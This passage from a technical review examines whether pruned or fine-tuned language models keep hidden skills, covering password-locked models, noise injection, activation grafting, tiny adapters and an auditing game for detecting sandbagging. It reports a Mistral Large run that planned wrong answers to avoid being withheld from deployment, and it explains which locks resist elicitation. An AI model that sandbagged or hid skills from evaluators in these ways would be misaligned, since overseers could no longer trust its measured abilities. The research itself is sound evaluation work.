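| HumanEval | 87.2% | 0.6% | 87.8% |
| MBPP | 88.0% | 4.0% | 85.2% |
| GSM8K | 76.4% | 61.5% | 75.1% |
| GPQA | 51.5% | 26.8% | 19.2% |

Someone who checked only MMLU would think RAMPr had done little harm, and someone who checked only programming would think the same of REAP.

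Zhou and colleagues then repeated the pruning with only the five groups of free-form text. Scores rose from 0.61% to 63.41% on HumanEval and from 4.00% to 66.80% on MBPP, but the model kept only 80.0% of its original multiple-choice performance, down from 90.7%. Extra data cannot explain the recovery, because both mixes included the code text and the second had 640 texts, compared with 1,408 in the first.

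Competition for places can probably explain the loss of coding ability. Suppose one neuron scores 10 on code and 0 on everything else, while another scores 2 on each of the six multiple-choice groups. When scores are summed across all eleven groups, the second neuron wins by 12 to 10. Without the multiple-choice groups, the first wins by 10 to 0. But summing doesn't fully explain the loss. Zhou and colleagues also tried ranking each neuron by its largest share of importance in any single group, which should protect specialists, and the model still scored only 1.8% on HumanEval with eleven groups.

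This collapse is an extreme case. The same model scored about 80% on both programming tests when a quarter of the neurons were removed instead of half. Two newer models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, scored 94.5% and 87.2% on HumanEval after losing half their expert neurons. But their GPQA scores fell by more than half, from 80.8% to 36.4% and from 57.1% to 25.3%, so they too had damage that the programming tests and MMLU would not have revealed.

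### Why both sets of results can be true

Salim and colleagues' finding is compatible with the collapse in Qwen3 because the two results come from different tests. Salim and colleagues tested mathematics and general knowledge but not programming, and the pruned Qwen3 model also kept most of its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In a model with four experts, if mathematics needs A and B and programming needs C and D, each skill would survive the removal of the two experts it does not need, but removing any expert would harm one of the skills.

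In most of the studies, a model can lose a quarter of its experts or expert neurons without much harm on most tests, because the remaining ones can cover many skills at once. When half are removed, the rest cannot cover as many skills, and the calibration text determines which skills the model keeps.

These two differences don't explain everything. Salim and colleagues included GSM8K, and gpt-oss-20b held up on mathematics after calibration on general text, whereas Mixtral and Qwen3 lost much of their GSM8K scores. This may be because the models differ in how much their experts overlap. Nobody has yet pruned gpt-oss-20b to half its experts on general text and published its programming scores alongside its MMLU score. Doing so would be an easy way to find out whether it loses skills that Salim and colleagues did not test.

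### Lost or latent?

As with pruned dense models, a score of 0.6% on HumanEval doesn't prove that the skill is gone. The recovery to 63% isn't evidence that the damaged model still had it, because the recovered model kept a different set of neurons. Finding out would require tests on the damaged model itself.

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned their pruned Mixtral models on a large set of mathematics problems. The gap between the models pruned with the two calibration sets disappeared, and both scored 79.5% on GSM8K, compared with 81.4% for the intact model after the same training. The skill may have survived in the remaining experts, or the training may have taught the pruned models most of what they had lost, since it also raised the intact model's score by more than 20 points (with a somewhat different prompt).

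### Checking a pruned model

Multiple-choice tests understate the damage here, as they did for pruned dense models, because the model usually doesn't have to write anything. Lasby and colleagues also tested expert merging, which averages several experts into one instead of deleting them. After one merging method halved the number of experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model averaged 54.2% on multiple-choice tests, higher than any of the pruned versions, but its creative-writing score fell from 81.1% to 0.8%.

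Even light pruning can harm performance outside the tests a developer cares about. Zhou and colleagues evaluated a version of GLM-4.7-Flash from which REAP had removed a quarter of the experts. Its HumanEval score barely fell, from 91.5% to 90.9%, and it did better than the intact model on competition mathematics. But its score on CMMLU, a test of knowledge in Chinese, fell from 72.2% to 55.4%.

A developer can look for losses of this kind by testing languages and tasks that were not in the calibration text, but can't test for a skill nobody knows about. If the router picks an expert only after a password, pruning is likely to delete that expert, as it deleted the adder in Network A, and ordinary benchmark scores will stay the same. A low score on one sample of text also doesn't show that an expert is useless. Pruning Qwen3 after calibration on Wikipedia text removed some experts that it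 needed for school mathematics.

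## Fine-tuning models whose skills were deliberately hidden

When a pruned model fails a test, it is hard to tell whether the skill is gone or only hard to bring out. Researchers can avoid this problem by hiding a skill themselves, because they then know that the model has it and which input reveals it. If a test finds nothing, they know that the test missed the skill. Naturally hidden skills would be more realistic examples, but Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that only a few are known.

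For a password-locked model, whose hidden skill needs a password in the prompt, the scores with and without the password give a scale for judging any other method:

recovery = (score after elicitation − score without password) / (score with password − score without password)

If a model scores 20% without the password, 80% with it and 65% after fine-tuning, then fine-tuning has recovered 45 of the 60 hidden percentage points, or 75%. If nobody locked the model, its best possible score is unknown, so 65% after fine-tuning might be its best or far below it.

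### An intact skill under a thin wrapper

An earlier experiment tested whether fine-tuning removes an old skill or only covers it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, trained small language models to count letters in artificial strings. In one version, 99.9% of the counting examples asked for the letter *a* and 0.1% for *b*. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to count *b*, using strings that always contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model could get every training answer right with a shortcut:

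answer = (number of *a*'s) + 1

For a string with four *a*'s, the shortcut gives 5, which is correct if the string has five *b*'s but wrong if it has two. The fine-tuned models did well only on strings that fitted the pattern, as expected if they used the shortcut. Their accuracy at counting *a* also collapsed, as if they had lost the old skill.

Jain and colleagues tested whether the model had lost its old skill of counting *a*'s by looking for the neurons whose removal most improved it. After a light fine-tuning, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the skill and made the model worse at the new task. Deleting so few neurons is very unlikely to create a counting circuit, so the original must have survived. The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one quantity from a network's activations, and it could still recover the number of *a*'s from the fine-tuned model.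 The old circuit was therefore still running on inputs where the model no longer gave its result, which means the skill was blocked rather than unreached. Jain and colleagues call the few neurons that alter the result a wrapper.

Retraining gave weaker evidence. The fine-tuned model took about 3,000 steps to count *a* perfectly again. A comparison model that had learned to count *b* but not *a* needed 4,500 steps and larger weight updates. When the original training had included plenty of both letters, the old skill came back within 100 to 1,000 steps.

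The counting task also favoured a wrapper, because a model that adds one to the number of *a*'s still has to count them. In a related experiment, larger updates and training on strings without the shortcut did change what the model attended to. Fine-tuning can therefore alter an old computation, especially when the new task doesn't require it.

A second experiment avoided this problem. Jain and colleagues trained models on simple children's stories, then fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists. Two of the six models put twists in only 12% of their stories, the same share as a comparison model that had never seen twists in training. After 30 steps of training to write twists, the two models reached 56% and 44%, while the comparison model reached 31%. The comparison model had caught up by 3,000 steps. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests samples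 of about 16 stories, so these differences could be due to chance. The models' prediction error is stronger evidence, because within 30 to 300 steps it fell to a level that the comparison models never reached.

### How a password lock works and what undoes it

Greenblatt and colleagues lock a model by fine-tuning it on two sets of examples:

{(*x*, weak answer)} and {(password + *x* + password, strong answer)}

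Here *x* is a problem, the weak answer comes from a much less capable model, and the strong answer usually comes from a version of the same model that the researchers had trained to do the task well. In the programming experiment, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model learned to imitate Pythia-1B's poor code unless the password was present.

The researchers fine-tuned the locked models on correct solutions to problems given without the password. In programming and mathematics, a single solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 solutions did little better than 4. Recovering performance on MMLU's multiple-choice questions took a few hundred answers. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a full written solution is more informative than a single letter and harder to memorise. One solution can't teach a model to program, so the training must have removed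 the lock rather than retaught the skill.

Unlocking one kind of problem usually unlocked others. Training on 512 problems from one branch of mathematics, or from one level of difficulty, fully restored performance on the rest. Unlocking also carried over between subjects with different passwords, although those locks were weaker to begin with. A model probably learns one general switch between good and poor answers because one is enough to fit the training examples.

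Later work by Le and colleagues supports this explanation. They located the switch in a locked model's activations using one set of questions, then used it to restore the model's performance on another set. A switch located with school science questions also restored performance on questions about hazardous biology. Across Qwen models of four sizes, recovery on the second set of questions averaged 91–98%, about the same as on the first. But the switch depended on how the researchers had hidden the skill. A switch located in a model that had only been told to underperform recovered almost nothing in a password-locked one.

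Fine-tuning worked less well when the demonstrations were poor. Locked models trained on solutions from Llama 7B, a weaker model, outperformed Llama 7B but often remained far below their full ability, no matter how many solutions they were trained on. This would seriously limit evaluators if a model's hidden skill exceeded that of the people writing the demonstrations.

If evaluators can recognise a good answer but not write one, they can use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked model attempt 640 problems, trained it on the best 64 attempts, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden skill in programming, but did much worse in mathematics, where the model was imitating Pythia-1B and so almost never produced a correct solution. A model that succeeds once in 10 attempts produces about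 64 correct solutions in 640 attempts, enough to fill the training set, but a model that succeeds once in 1,000 has a 53% chance of producing none.

### Which methods recover the most

Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, compared prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning as ways to recover hidden skills. Activation steering changes a model's activations while it runs, for instance by adding a fixed list of numbers to them. The researchers tested ordinary password-locked models and a tougher variant trained with circuit-breaking, which here diverts the model's internal states when the password is absent. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden skill in both kinds of model, but steering failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the skill in the circuit-broken model. The researchers concluded that evaluators should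 fine-tune whenever they can.

Le and colleagues found that steering had failed because of how it was done. Their method, reference-grafting, sets an internal quantity to a chosen value instead of adding a fixed amount to it:

*h*′ = *h* + (*t* − *h*·*v*)*v*

Here *h* is the list of activations at one layer, and *v* is the direction that separates locked states from unlocked ones. The product *h*·*v* measures the model's position along that direction, and *t* is its usual position when the password is present. In one small Qwen model, the position was about −28 when locked and 68 when unlocked. Accuracy jumped when the position reached about 31, so setting it to zero left the model on the locked side.

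Grafting recovered 94–101% of the gap in eleven password-locked models, about as much as fine-tuning. It also recovered 94% and 99% in two of Hofstätter and colleagues' own password-locked models, and 44% in a third. To find *v* and *t*, Le and colleagues needed a few examples of the unlocked model. When they tried without the password, they recovered only about 28%.

Circuit-breaking was much harder to undo. On Le and colleagues' own circuit-broken models, grafting recovered nothing and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. Yet the models still performed almost normally with the password, and removing the weights added by circuit-breaking restored the ordinary password lock, so the skill had been blocked rather than destroyed.

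In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) got a very different ranking on Hofstätter and colleagues' two kinds of model. The table shows accuracy without the password for two versions of Mistral, where "instruct" means trained to follow instructions. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices instead of the original weights.

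| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Supplying the start of the answer | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Random noise in the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
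| Training selected attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

On the password-locked models, simple prompting beat both kinds of fine-tuning. A likely reason is that the fine-tuning used very few multiple-choice demonstrations, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for MMLU. Fine-tuning results also varied a lot between runs. The ranking of methods therefore depends on the lock and the demonstrations, and a failed attempt at fine-tuning is weak evidence that a skill is absent.

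### Adding noise to the weights

Fine-tuning needs correct answers, or at least a way to recognise them during training. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tried a method that needs neither to change the model. They added a small random number to each weight, tested the altered model, and repeated this with stronger and stronger noise. They measured the effect with an improvement ratio:

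φ = best score at any noise level / score without noise

Noise should rarely help a model that already performs as well as it can. But if a model's skill is being suppressed, noise may disrupt the suppression before it ruins the skill. For each model and test, the researchers tried 100 strengths of noise with five random draws and kept the best result.

Adding noise raised the scores of models told to underperform in all 17 combinations of model and test that the researchers analysed statistically. With noise, Llama-8B scored 1.18 times as high on questions about hazardous knowledge, and Phi-3-medium scored 10.3 times as high on school science questions. When the same models were told to do their best, their scores with noise were 1.07 and 1.03 times as high, respectively.

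Large ratios can exaggerate how much skill came back. A score can't exceed 100%, so a ratio of 10.3 means Phi-3-medium started below 10%. Random guessing on four-option questions gives about 25%, so the model must have been avoiding correct answers. Noise that only made it guess at random would have more than doubled its score, even if it used none of its knowledge.

Mistral Large was asked to do its best on 30 school mathematics problems, but was then given a note stating that developers would not deploy it if it did too well. It solved 66.6% of the problems, and its written reasoning included plans to answer incorrectly. Two versions of the model with added noise solved all 30, which guessing can't explain. Their reasoning didn't mention the note, so the noise may have worked by making the model ignore it.

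Noise was far less effective on most of the password-locked models in later studies. Tice and colleagues had reported ratios of 5.0 and 3.1 for two such models, but Le and colleagues found that noise recovered at most 3% of the gap between locked and unlocked scores in any of the eleven they tested. A high ratio can accompany low recovery when the locked score is very low. For example, if a model scores 4% without its password and 80% with it, a fivefold increase raises the locked score to 20%, which closes 21% of the gap. Still, the results suggest that a trained lock often withstands noise better than an instruction in the prompt does.

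The gains from adding noise suggest that suppression by prompt is more fragile than the skill it hides. To suppress the skill, a model has to detect the instruction, retain it and avoid the answer it would otherwise give, and noise could disrupt any of these steps. The gains fit a blocked skill better than an inactive one, because random changes are more likely to break a blocking mechanism than to activate the right silent circuit. But noise changes weights throughout the network, so it can't locate the mechanism.

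Niyigaba and colleagues tested more specific locations by switching off attention heads. They linked two heads if their outputs varied together from question to question, then picked the heads that lost the most links to related heads when the model was told to underperform. In all four models, switching these heads off raised scores more than switching off random heads. When the models were trying to answer correctly, switching off the same heads lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points, so these heads seem to matter more for suppressing the skill than for the skill itself. They are also active during the test, since switching off inactive heads would have had no effect.

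### A blind test of detection

In the experiments so far, the researchers knew which models were hiding skills. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a team could work this out without being told. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of which did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a trigger. A second team had to identify these two without flagging the three harmless models.

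The second team first spent up to 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and using probes meant to detect deception. It classified one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three harmless models and recommended deploying only Cedar, which was underperforming on most of the tests. One of the harmless models was a small Llama model that looked much larger because it had extra layers that did nothing. The team was 95% confident that this model was deliberately underperforming. It had expected all five models to be more capable than the small model it used for comparison, so ordinary weakness looked suspicious.

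The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. For a given test, it trained a model repeatedly on one correct solution from a stronger model and kept the version that scored best. Cedar's scores rose above what its password could unlock, which revealed that it had been underperforming. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because it ran out of time to try the method in every case. The researchers later confirmed that one demonstration would also have restored the performance of Oak, the other underperforming model.

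But fine-tuning also helped models that weren't hiding any skills. One harmless model improved by 10 points on difficult science questions. On noughts and crosses, several models reached nearly 100% after one demonstration, because the opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves. For Oak, the gain overstated how much the model had been hiding. Its trigger raised its score on a hacking test by 13 points, while training on one demonstration raised it by about 35. A large gain after training therefore doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging or reliably show how much it was holding back.

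Training a model on one task does not always unlock a skill hidden in another. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and training it on a science question improved its hacking score by 17 points. But training on other tasks made almost no difference to the hacking score of Oak, which underperformed only on hacking. Greenblatt and colleagues' models may have been easy to unlock across subjects because their locks covered them all.

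The researchers tried noise after the game, but it detected underperformance poorly. The average improvement ratio was 1.09 on tasks where a model was underperforming and 1.04 on tasks where it was not. Models prompted to underperform typically had ratios of about 2.

### Are trained locks too easy to undo?

The locks in all these experiments were added late in training, so they may be much shallower than suppression that develops during ordinary training. Jain and colleagues' results give this some support, since brief fine-tuning often left the old skill intact. Greenblatt and colleagues add that a password is an unusually simple condition, and that training the strong answers into the locked model may make them easier to bring back. In two of their four main tasks, correctness rose slightly even after training on the weak model's own answers, which should have taught the locked model nothing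 better. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, found that even unrelated training undid ordinary locks. A tougher lock lasted longer but failed with more training.

To test the objection, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models with 18 million parameters that had a lock from the start. The models had to apply sequences of simple functions to four digits, and without the password they skipped half of the functions. Unlocking them took little data, but two to four times as much as unlocking similar models that were locked later. So, at least in models this small, a lock present from the start is harder to remove, but fine-tuning still removes it.

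Le and colleagues suppressed models' skills without using a password or examples of bad answers to copy. They used reinforcement learning to reward a model for answering incorrectly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. One model scored 85% normally and 4% on prompts that suggested a test. Grafting recovered 95–101% of the gap in models from three families, so it isn't limited to password-locked models. However, when the researchers trained four models to underperform while writing out full answers, they could not unlock three of them without damaging their fluency.

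These replies weaken the objection but don't remove it, because researchers still chose what to suppress in every case and trained the model to do it. A model that underperforms for its own reasons might also react to attempts to unlock it, which a fixed lock can't do. Taylor and colleagues note, however, that such a model might be easier to detect if it had to reason in writing about when to underperform. Locked models are therefore better for showing that a method fails than for showing that it works. Evaluators have good reason not to rely solely on a method that misses a skill behind a simple password, but a method that finds the skill may still fail when nobody designed the suppression.

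## How small a change to the weights can bring out a skill

Training on a single worked solution could unlock most of a password-locked model's programming skill, but that training could change many weights. Other experiments limit the number of trainable weights instead of the number of examples. They freeze nearly all of an ordinary model, one with no deliberate lock, and measure how much of the usual benefit of fine-tuning remains.

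### Training a handful of random weights

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) trained only a randomly chosen set of weights. Recovery was measured much as in the password-lock experiments, but with the fully fine-tuned model as the top of the scale. Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to 50% of the gap between the pretrained and fully fine-tuned models, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. In a model with 8 billion weights, 100 weights are one in every 80 million. The pattern held across task formats, subjects, model sizes and model families, including models trained to reason.

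Recovery followed a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. If the curve is drawn against the logarithm of the number of trained weights, every tenfold increase in that number multiplies the odds *r*/(1 − *r*) by the same factor, where *r* is the recovery. Suppose training 100 weights gives 50% recovery and training 10,000 gives 95%, so the first 100 contribute more than the next 9,900. The odds then rise from 1 to 19 over two tenfold increases, or about 4.4 times for each, so training 1,000 weights would give about 81% recovery.

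Networks with no existing skill to bring out seem to need far larger changes than pretrained ones. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) describes training along random directions, where each trained number moves many weights at once in fixed random proportions. The researchers fine-tuned bert-tiny, a very small pretrained language model, to judge whether film reviews were positive. Training went from failing to succeeding at roughly 1,800 to 2,600 trained numbers, equal to 0.43–0.62% of the number of weights they allowed to move. For small networks trained from scratch, the figure was 14–32%. The two groups differed in task, architecture and definition of success, and the researchers warn against extending the result to large language models. Still, a difference in this direction is what one would expect if pretraining had already taught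 the network most of what the task required.

A variation on Network B shows how weights chosen at random can switch on a skill. Suppose the blocker also receives signals from 1,000 other neurons, each of which outputs 1 on every input, through weights *u* that all start at zero:

*k* = ReLU(1 − *t* + *u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*₁₀₀₀)

Setting any ten of these weights to −0.1 lowers the blocker's total from 1 to 0 when the trigger is absent, so the blocker no longer subtracts anything and the network adds. These weights play no part in the addition itself, which the adder still carries out with its original weights. Setting a single weight to −1 would work equally well, but that weight has to move ten times as far as each of the ten, so changing fewer weights does not necessarily mean changing the network less.

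### Adapters with 13 trained numbers

Engineers usually save on training with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix *W* and adds the product of two thin matrices:

*W*′ = *W* + *AB*

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, *A* is *d* × *r* and *B* is *r* × *k*, where *r* is a small number called the rank. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, ordinary training adjusts 16.8 million weights, while a rank-1 adapter adjusts 8,192 numbers. But a language model has hundreds of matrices, so even the smallest possible LoRA for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 trains about 3 million numbers, according to *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026).

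Their method, TinyLoRA, builds on an earlier one called LoRA-XS. Any matrix can be broken into directions, ranked by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. LoRA-XS keeps the top *r* directions and trains only a small *r* × *r* matrix *R* that recombines them:

*W*′ = *W* + *U*Σ*RV*ᵀ

Here *U* and *V* hold the directions and Σ their strengths, all frozen. TinyLoRA then replaces *R* with a mixture of fixed random matrices *P*:

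*R* = *v*₁*P*₁ + *v*₂*P*₂ + … + *v*ᵤ*P*ᵤ

Training adjusts only the mixing numbers *v*. Several weight matrices can share the same *v*, so the whole model can have as few as one trained number. Changing one of these numbers changes millions of weights, so training 13 numbers changes far more than 13 weights.

Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The model scored 91% with 13 trained parameters and 95% with 120. At 16 bits each, 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, enough to store 26 letters of text. A method for solving word problems would hardly fit in that space, so most of it must come from the frozen weights.

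The size of the improvement is less certain, because the paper contains two baselines for the same untrained model. With a baseline of 76%, the gain is 15 points. The other baseline, from another group's evaluation, is 88.2%. A version with 13 numbers trained on harder problems scored 91.8%, only 3.6 points above that. If the baselines differ because of the prompt or the required answer format, most of the 15-point gain may come from presentation.

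Harder tests leave more room for improvement. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests, including GSM8K, after reinforcement learning on difficult problems.

| Numbers trained | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 13–16 | 37.1% | 50.1% | not reported |
| 196–252 | 45.0% | 53.2% | 43.7% |
| 392–504 | 46.1% | 54.4% | 52.8% |
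| 100,000–130,000 | 46.9% | 54.6% | 55.0% |
| All weights | 48.0% | 55.2% | 59.5% |

Training 13 numbers recovered about 66% of the gain from full training in the 7B-Instruct model, and training 16 recovered about 29% in the smaller one. The mathematics model needed 392 to recover 70%. These percentages are approximate because the scores in the first and last rows come from the other group's runs.

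Supervised training on worked solutions did much worse than reinforcement learning with so few numbers. On GSM8K, it reached 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because supervised training pushes a model to reproduce everything in a solution, including wording and layout that don't affect the answer. A reward for a right or wrong answer carries at most one bit per attempt, and it only reflects whether the answer was right. An adapter with 13 numbers may have room for what the model learns from these rewards, but not for all the details of the worked solutions.

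This is compatible with some password-locked models needing only one demonstration, because their training could adjust far more weights. Limiting the number of examples is different from limiting the number of weights that training can change. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring both on the same scale, by the bits of generalizable information that a model absorbs in fine-tuning.

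### Model family, size and earlier exposure to the test

Qwen models generally needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance. With 100 trained parameters, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 60% on GSM8K, while a Qwen model of the same size averaged 74%. With fewer than five, the Llama model barely improved on its baseline.

A tiny adapter may be enough for Qwen because the model had already seen similar problems. Morris and colleagues raise this possibility and cite another group's work on contaminated tests, but did not check it themselves. If Qwen had memorised answers to GSM8K, the adapter might be switching on recall rather than reasoning, which would still be a latent capability but a much less useful one. A Llama model also reached 85% with about 500 trained numbers, so exposure is unlikely to explain everything unless Llama had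 seen the problems too. Training the same adapters and testing them on problems written after the models' release would help settle this.

The adapters may also have taught the models mainly to write longer answers, which are known to improve scores in mathematics. Morris and colleagues think the necessary knowledge may already be in the weights, so that only the style needs to change. They tested only mathematical tasks, so it is unclear whether 13 numbers would bring out a skill that longer answers don't improve.

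Model size also matters within a single family. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 29 pieces of reasoning written by DeepSeek R1. The 32-billion-parameter model recovered substantial reasoning performance. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models gained little or got worse, even though they became better at predicting the reasoning text. They had apparently learned only to imitate its style. A rank-1 LoRA also worked well in the 32-billion-parameter model. It trained only 0.03% as many parameters as full fine-tuning, but that is still about 10 million.

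### Random changes to every weight

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, went further and dispensed with training steps altogether. They added a small random number to every weight of a model and tested whether its score improved. They call the chance of an improvement of at least *m* the solution density:

δ(*m*) = probability that score(θ + ε) ≥ score(θ) + *m*

where θ is the full set of weights and ε is the random change. In Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, this density rose steadily with size. The helpful changes were specialised, so those that most improved performance on one task tended to harm it on others.

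The researchers then tried thousands of random changes, kept the 50 best versions, and chose each answer by a vote among them. This mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning that used the same amount of training computation. Part of the gain came from better formatting, as it did for some of the methods they compared it with. Random changes can therefore improve a score without uncovering any hidden reasoning ability.

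A smaller experiment suggests why the method needs a pretrained model. Gan and Isola trained simple networks to continue curves, then gave them a straight line to continue. Random changes to an untrained network had almost no useful effect. When the network had learned many kinds of curve, some random changes made it continue the line much better. A network trained only on straight lines was already nearly perfect, so there was little left to improve.

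These results complicate the use of noise to detect sandbagging. Tice and colleagues kept the best result from 500 noisy versions of each model, and Gan and Isola's work suggests that the best of that many versions of a large model could outperform the original even if it isn't hiding anything. An evaluator would need to know how much honest models of similar size improve with noise, given the same number of attempts.

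### A subnetwork that was mostly rounding

If changing 100 weights can be enough to bring out a skill, ordinary training might also change only a few, and those few might show where the skill is located. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, May 2025) reported that reinforcement learning changes only 5–30% of a model's weights. It compared published models before and after this training, covering ten models and seven training algorithms. Supervised fine-tuning changed 85–94% of weights.

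Mukherjee and colleagues retrained the starting model, updating only the weights that reinforcement learning had changed the first time. The result was almost identical to the fully trained model, and in one experiment it scored 72.2% on a mathematics test, compared with the fully trained model's 69.8%. Two runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with about 37% expected by chance. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning works through a small, fairly consistent subnetwork while the rest of the model stays inert.

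The weights in these models are stored in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, for example, BF16 can represent 0.02002 and 0.02014 but nothing in between. Suppose a weight is 0.02002 and one training step adds 0.000003, a typical amount in reinforcement learning. The result, 0.020023, rounds back to 0.02002, so the stored BF16 value doesn't change. Training software usually keeps a 32-bit copy in which such steps accumulate, but it would take 21 of them in the same direction before the weight rounds to the next BF16 value.

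Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues pointed out in *The Path Not Taken* (November 2025) that a fixed tolerance is unreliable because the gaps between BF16 values grow with the size of the weight. Near 0.0005, the gap is about 0.000004, so a weight could move by two steps and still count as unchanged. With an exact comparison, they found that 36–92% of weights stayed the same in reinforcement learning. When they raised the learning rate, which makes each update larger, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

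*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that about 99% of weights received a non-zero training signal at each training step, but about 99% of the stored BF16 values stayed the same. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) provides the most direct comparison, with measurements of the same training run of Qwen3-30B-A3B in several number formats. On average, an update changed 99.5% of weights in the 32-bit copy, 2.4% in FP16 (a finer 16-bit format), 0.6% in BF16 and 0.07% in an 8-bit format.

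The changes were also spread widely across the experts. About 98% of the model's expert weight matrices changed in each of ten consecutive updates, and fewer than 0.5% stayed the same throughout.

These last figures are for single updates, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues compared models before and after training. Rounding alone does not explain why many weights end a long run unchanged, because small steps in a consistent direction would eventually add up to a visible change. Zhu and colleagues therefore argue that something else keeps the total change to those weights small, and rounding then makes it look like zero. The finding by Mukherjee and colleagues is still useful in practice, since a model that runs in BF16 uses only the rounded weights. But it does not mean that training has no effect on the other weights, let alone that the skill is contained in the ones that visibly changed.

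### Do updates avoid the most influential weights?

Zhu and colleagues think the structure of the pretrained model steers reinforcement learning away from the model's "principal" weights. They find these weights by rebuilding each matrix from its strongest directions and selecting the positions with the largest values. Visible changes fell on principal weights less often than chance would predict, and on small weights more often.

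Rounding could produce much of this pattern too. A step of 0.000003 changes the stored value of a weight near 0.0005 but not of one near 0.02, so large weights will seem to be updated less often even if every weight receives the same update. Zhu and colleagues also rotated and reordered parts of two layers without changing the model's behaviour. The positions that changed in those layers during training then overlapped with those from an ordinary run only as much as expected by chance. They take this as evidence that the model's structure influences where updates occur, but the alteration also changes which positions hold small weights, so rounding could also explain the result.

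Their experiments with frozen weights are more convincing because they don't depend on counting visible changes. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model could adjust only the most principal half of its weights, it learned more slowly than with any other selection they tried, including the other half. When it could adjust only non-principal and small weights, about 70% of the total, its progress closely matched ordinary training and it reached similar accuracy.

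TinyLoRA limits this claim, because it acts entirely through the strongest directions of each matrix and still works very well with reinforcement learning. The evidence supports the narrower claim that reinforcement learning can work without changing the principal weights, and that it visibly changes them less in ordinary runs. It doesn't support the idea that useful updates have to avoid the strongest directions.

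### Finding the switch and finding the skill

If training 100 randomly chosen weights brings out a skill, it is very unlikely that the model stores the skill in those weights. At 16 bits each, they can hold at most 200 bytes. If many other random sets work about as well, the skill can't be stored in all of them. More plausibly, the trained weights change how the model uses computation spread across other parts of the network, as the ten weights did in the modified Network B.

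The frozen-weight experiments also suggest that the weights training changes differ from the weights a skill needs. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which altering principal weights sharply damaged reasoning. Yet reinforcement learning improved reasoning while those weights stayed mostly frozen. A map of the weights that changed in training could therefore leave out many of the weights that reasoning depends on most.

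A small update doesn't prove that the skill was already there, because it can add something new if the missing piece is simple, such as a habit of writing longer answers. Researchers still dispute how much reinforcement learning adds to what a model could already do. A successful update also doesn't show whether the skill was unreached or blocked, since changing one number repaired each toy network. To locate the skill itself, an investigator would have to leave the switch on and remove other parts of the model until performance fails, allowing for backup components that may take over.

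A developer who wants to keep a skill hidden would probably achieve little by freezing or deleting the particular weights that brought it out, because someone else could train a different random set of weights.

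## Telling a skill that was brought out from one that was taught

When a model scores higher after fine-tuning, the training may have brought out a skill the weights already held, or it may have taught a new one. It is often impossible to tell which from the scores alone. For example, two models might each get 50% on a set of yes/no questions, one because it never learned the subject and the other because it doesn't apply what it learned. After training, both could reach 95%.

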